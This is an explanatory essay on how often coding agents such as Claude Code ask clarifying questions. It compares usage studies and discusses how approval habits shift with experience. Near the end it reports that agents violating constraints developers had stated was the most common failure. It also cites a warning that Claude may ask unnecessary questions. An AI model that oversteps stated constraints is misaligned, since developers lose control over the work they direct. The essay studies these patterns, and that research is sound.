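Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic separately sampled 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions to find the most common reasons for each.

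| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
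| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13 percent of Claude's stops were explicitly about unclear requests, but offering users a choice of approaches can also preview the work and settle something they left open. In some cases where users interrupted to supply missing context, Claude perhaps should have asked a question earlier.

The 5 percent for changed requirements probably understates how often people change their minds, because it covers only interruptions and leaves out users who wait for Claude to finish before asking for something different.

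These figures don't show that Claude asks well. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks. Claude classified the sessions, and the researchers could not read the conversations for privacy reasons. Complex tasks also contain more decisions, so even an agent that asked about a fixed share of decisions at random would ask more often on complex tasks.

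Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, found a less favourable result in public data. By September 2026 they had collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, a rate they call much lower than Anthropic's figure. Users interrupted it slightly more often than it asked for clarification. After about 46 percent of their prompts, they pushed back by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

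The two samples cover different users and months, and it isn't clear which difference matters more. Developers who share their logs are probably more experienced with agents than average. The 3 percent figure isn't necessarily too low, because many of the prompts to Claude were requests to explain code or perform routine operations, which often leave nothing to clarify.

SWE-chat also gives a rough idea of how often users change their goals. A model labelled the user as redirecting the goal in 4.6 percent of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8 percent of the others. Each session received only one label for the user's behaviour, so these figures could miss smaller changes of mind.

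### How approval changes with experience

Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

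Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step and watch for problems instead. But they may also attempt harder tasks, and some may have changed a default setting just because they found it inconvenient. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning than people who stopped using it earlier.

These shares describe an earlier version of the product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that on several plans, users no longer review each action by default. It reports that users had approved 97 percent of permission requests, which suggests that approval can become a habit, although most of the requests were probably for safe commands. Agents still need to ask clarifying questions without these requests, because permission to edit any file doesn't specify which quarters to use.

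### Questions that leave no trace

Logs record the questions that agents asked, but not the ones they should have asked. If the manager accepts a table in calendar quarters and discovers the error a month later, or quietly corrects it by hand, the log shows a successful session. Logs also don't show whether a question was necessary, because nobody knows what the agent would have done without the answer.

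Researchers can find some of the questions an agent should have asked by looking for complaints. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for cases in which a developer objected to what the agent did. About 5,800 of the sessions came from an early version of SWE-chat, so the two studies partly overlap. The search found 16,118 cases. In 27 percent of them, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44 percent of those misreadings, the instruction had left something important open. For example, one developer asked for pagination and got endless scrolling instead of numbered pages.

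Misreadings of incomplete instructions account for about 12 percent of the visible breakdowns. The most common problem, at 38 percent, was agents violating constraints that developers had stated. More clarifying questions wouldn't fix that, and some of the constraints were requests to stop asking for confirmation. The 12 percent is a rough estimate, because the model used to identify the causes was correct 72 percent of the time. It also omits wrong guesses that developers didn't notice or fixed without comment.

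Researchers can also look for questions an agent should have asked by counting the decisions it makes alone. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates from about 400,000 sessions that users make 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes 80 percent of those about how to do it. Claude probably didn't need to ask about most of its decisions, but the logs don't show which ones the user would have made differently.

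Researchers could show users a sample of these decisions after a session and ask which ones they would have wanted to make. This would reveal unstated assumptions that users hadn't complained about, but in hindsight, users might object to choices they wouldn't have wanted to be asked about. A randomised trial wouldn't rely on hindsight. A deployed agent could ask about a random half of the low-risk gaps it detected and state its guess for the rest. Researchers could then compare how much time users in each group spent answering questions and correcting the work.
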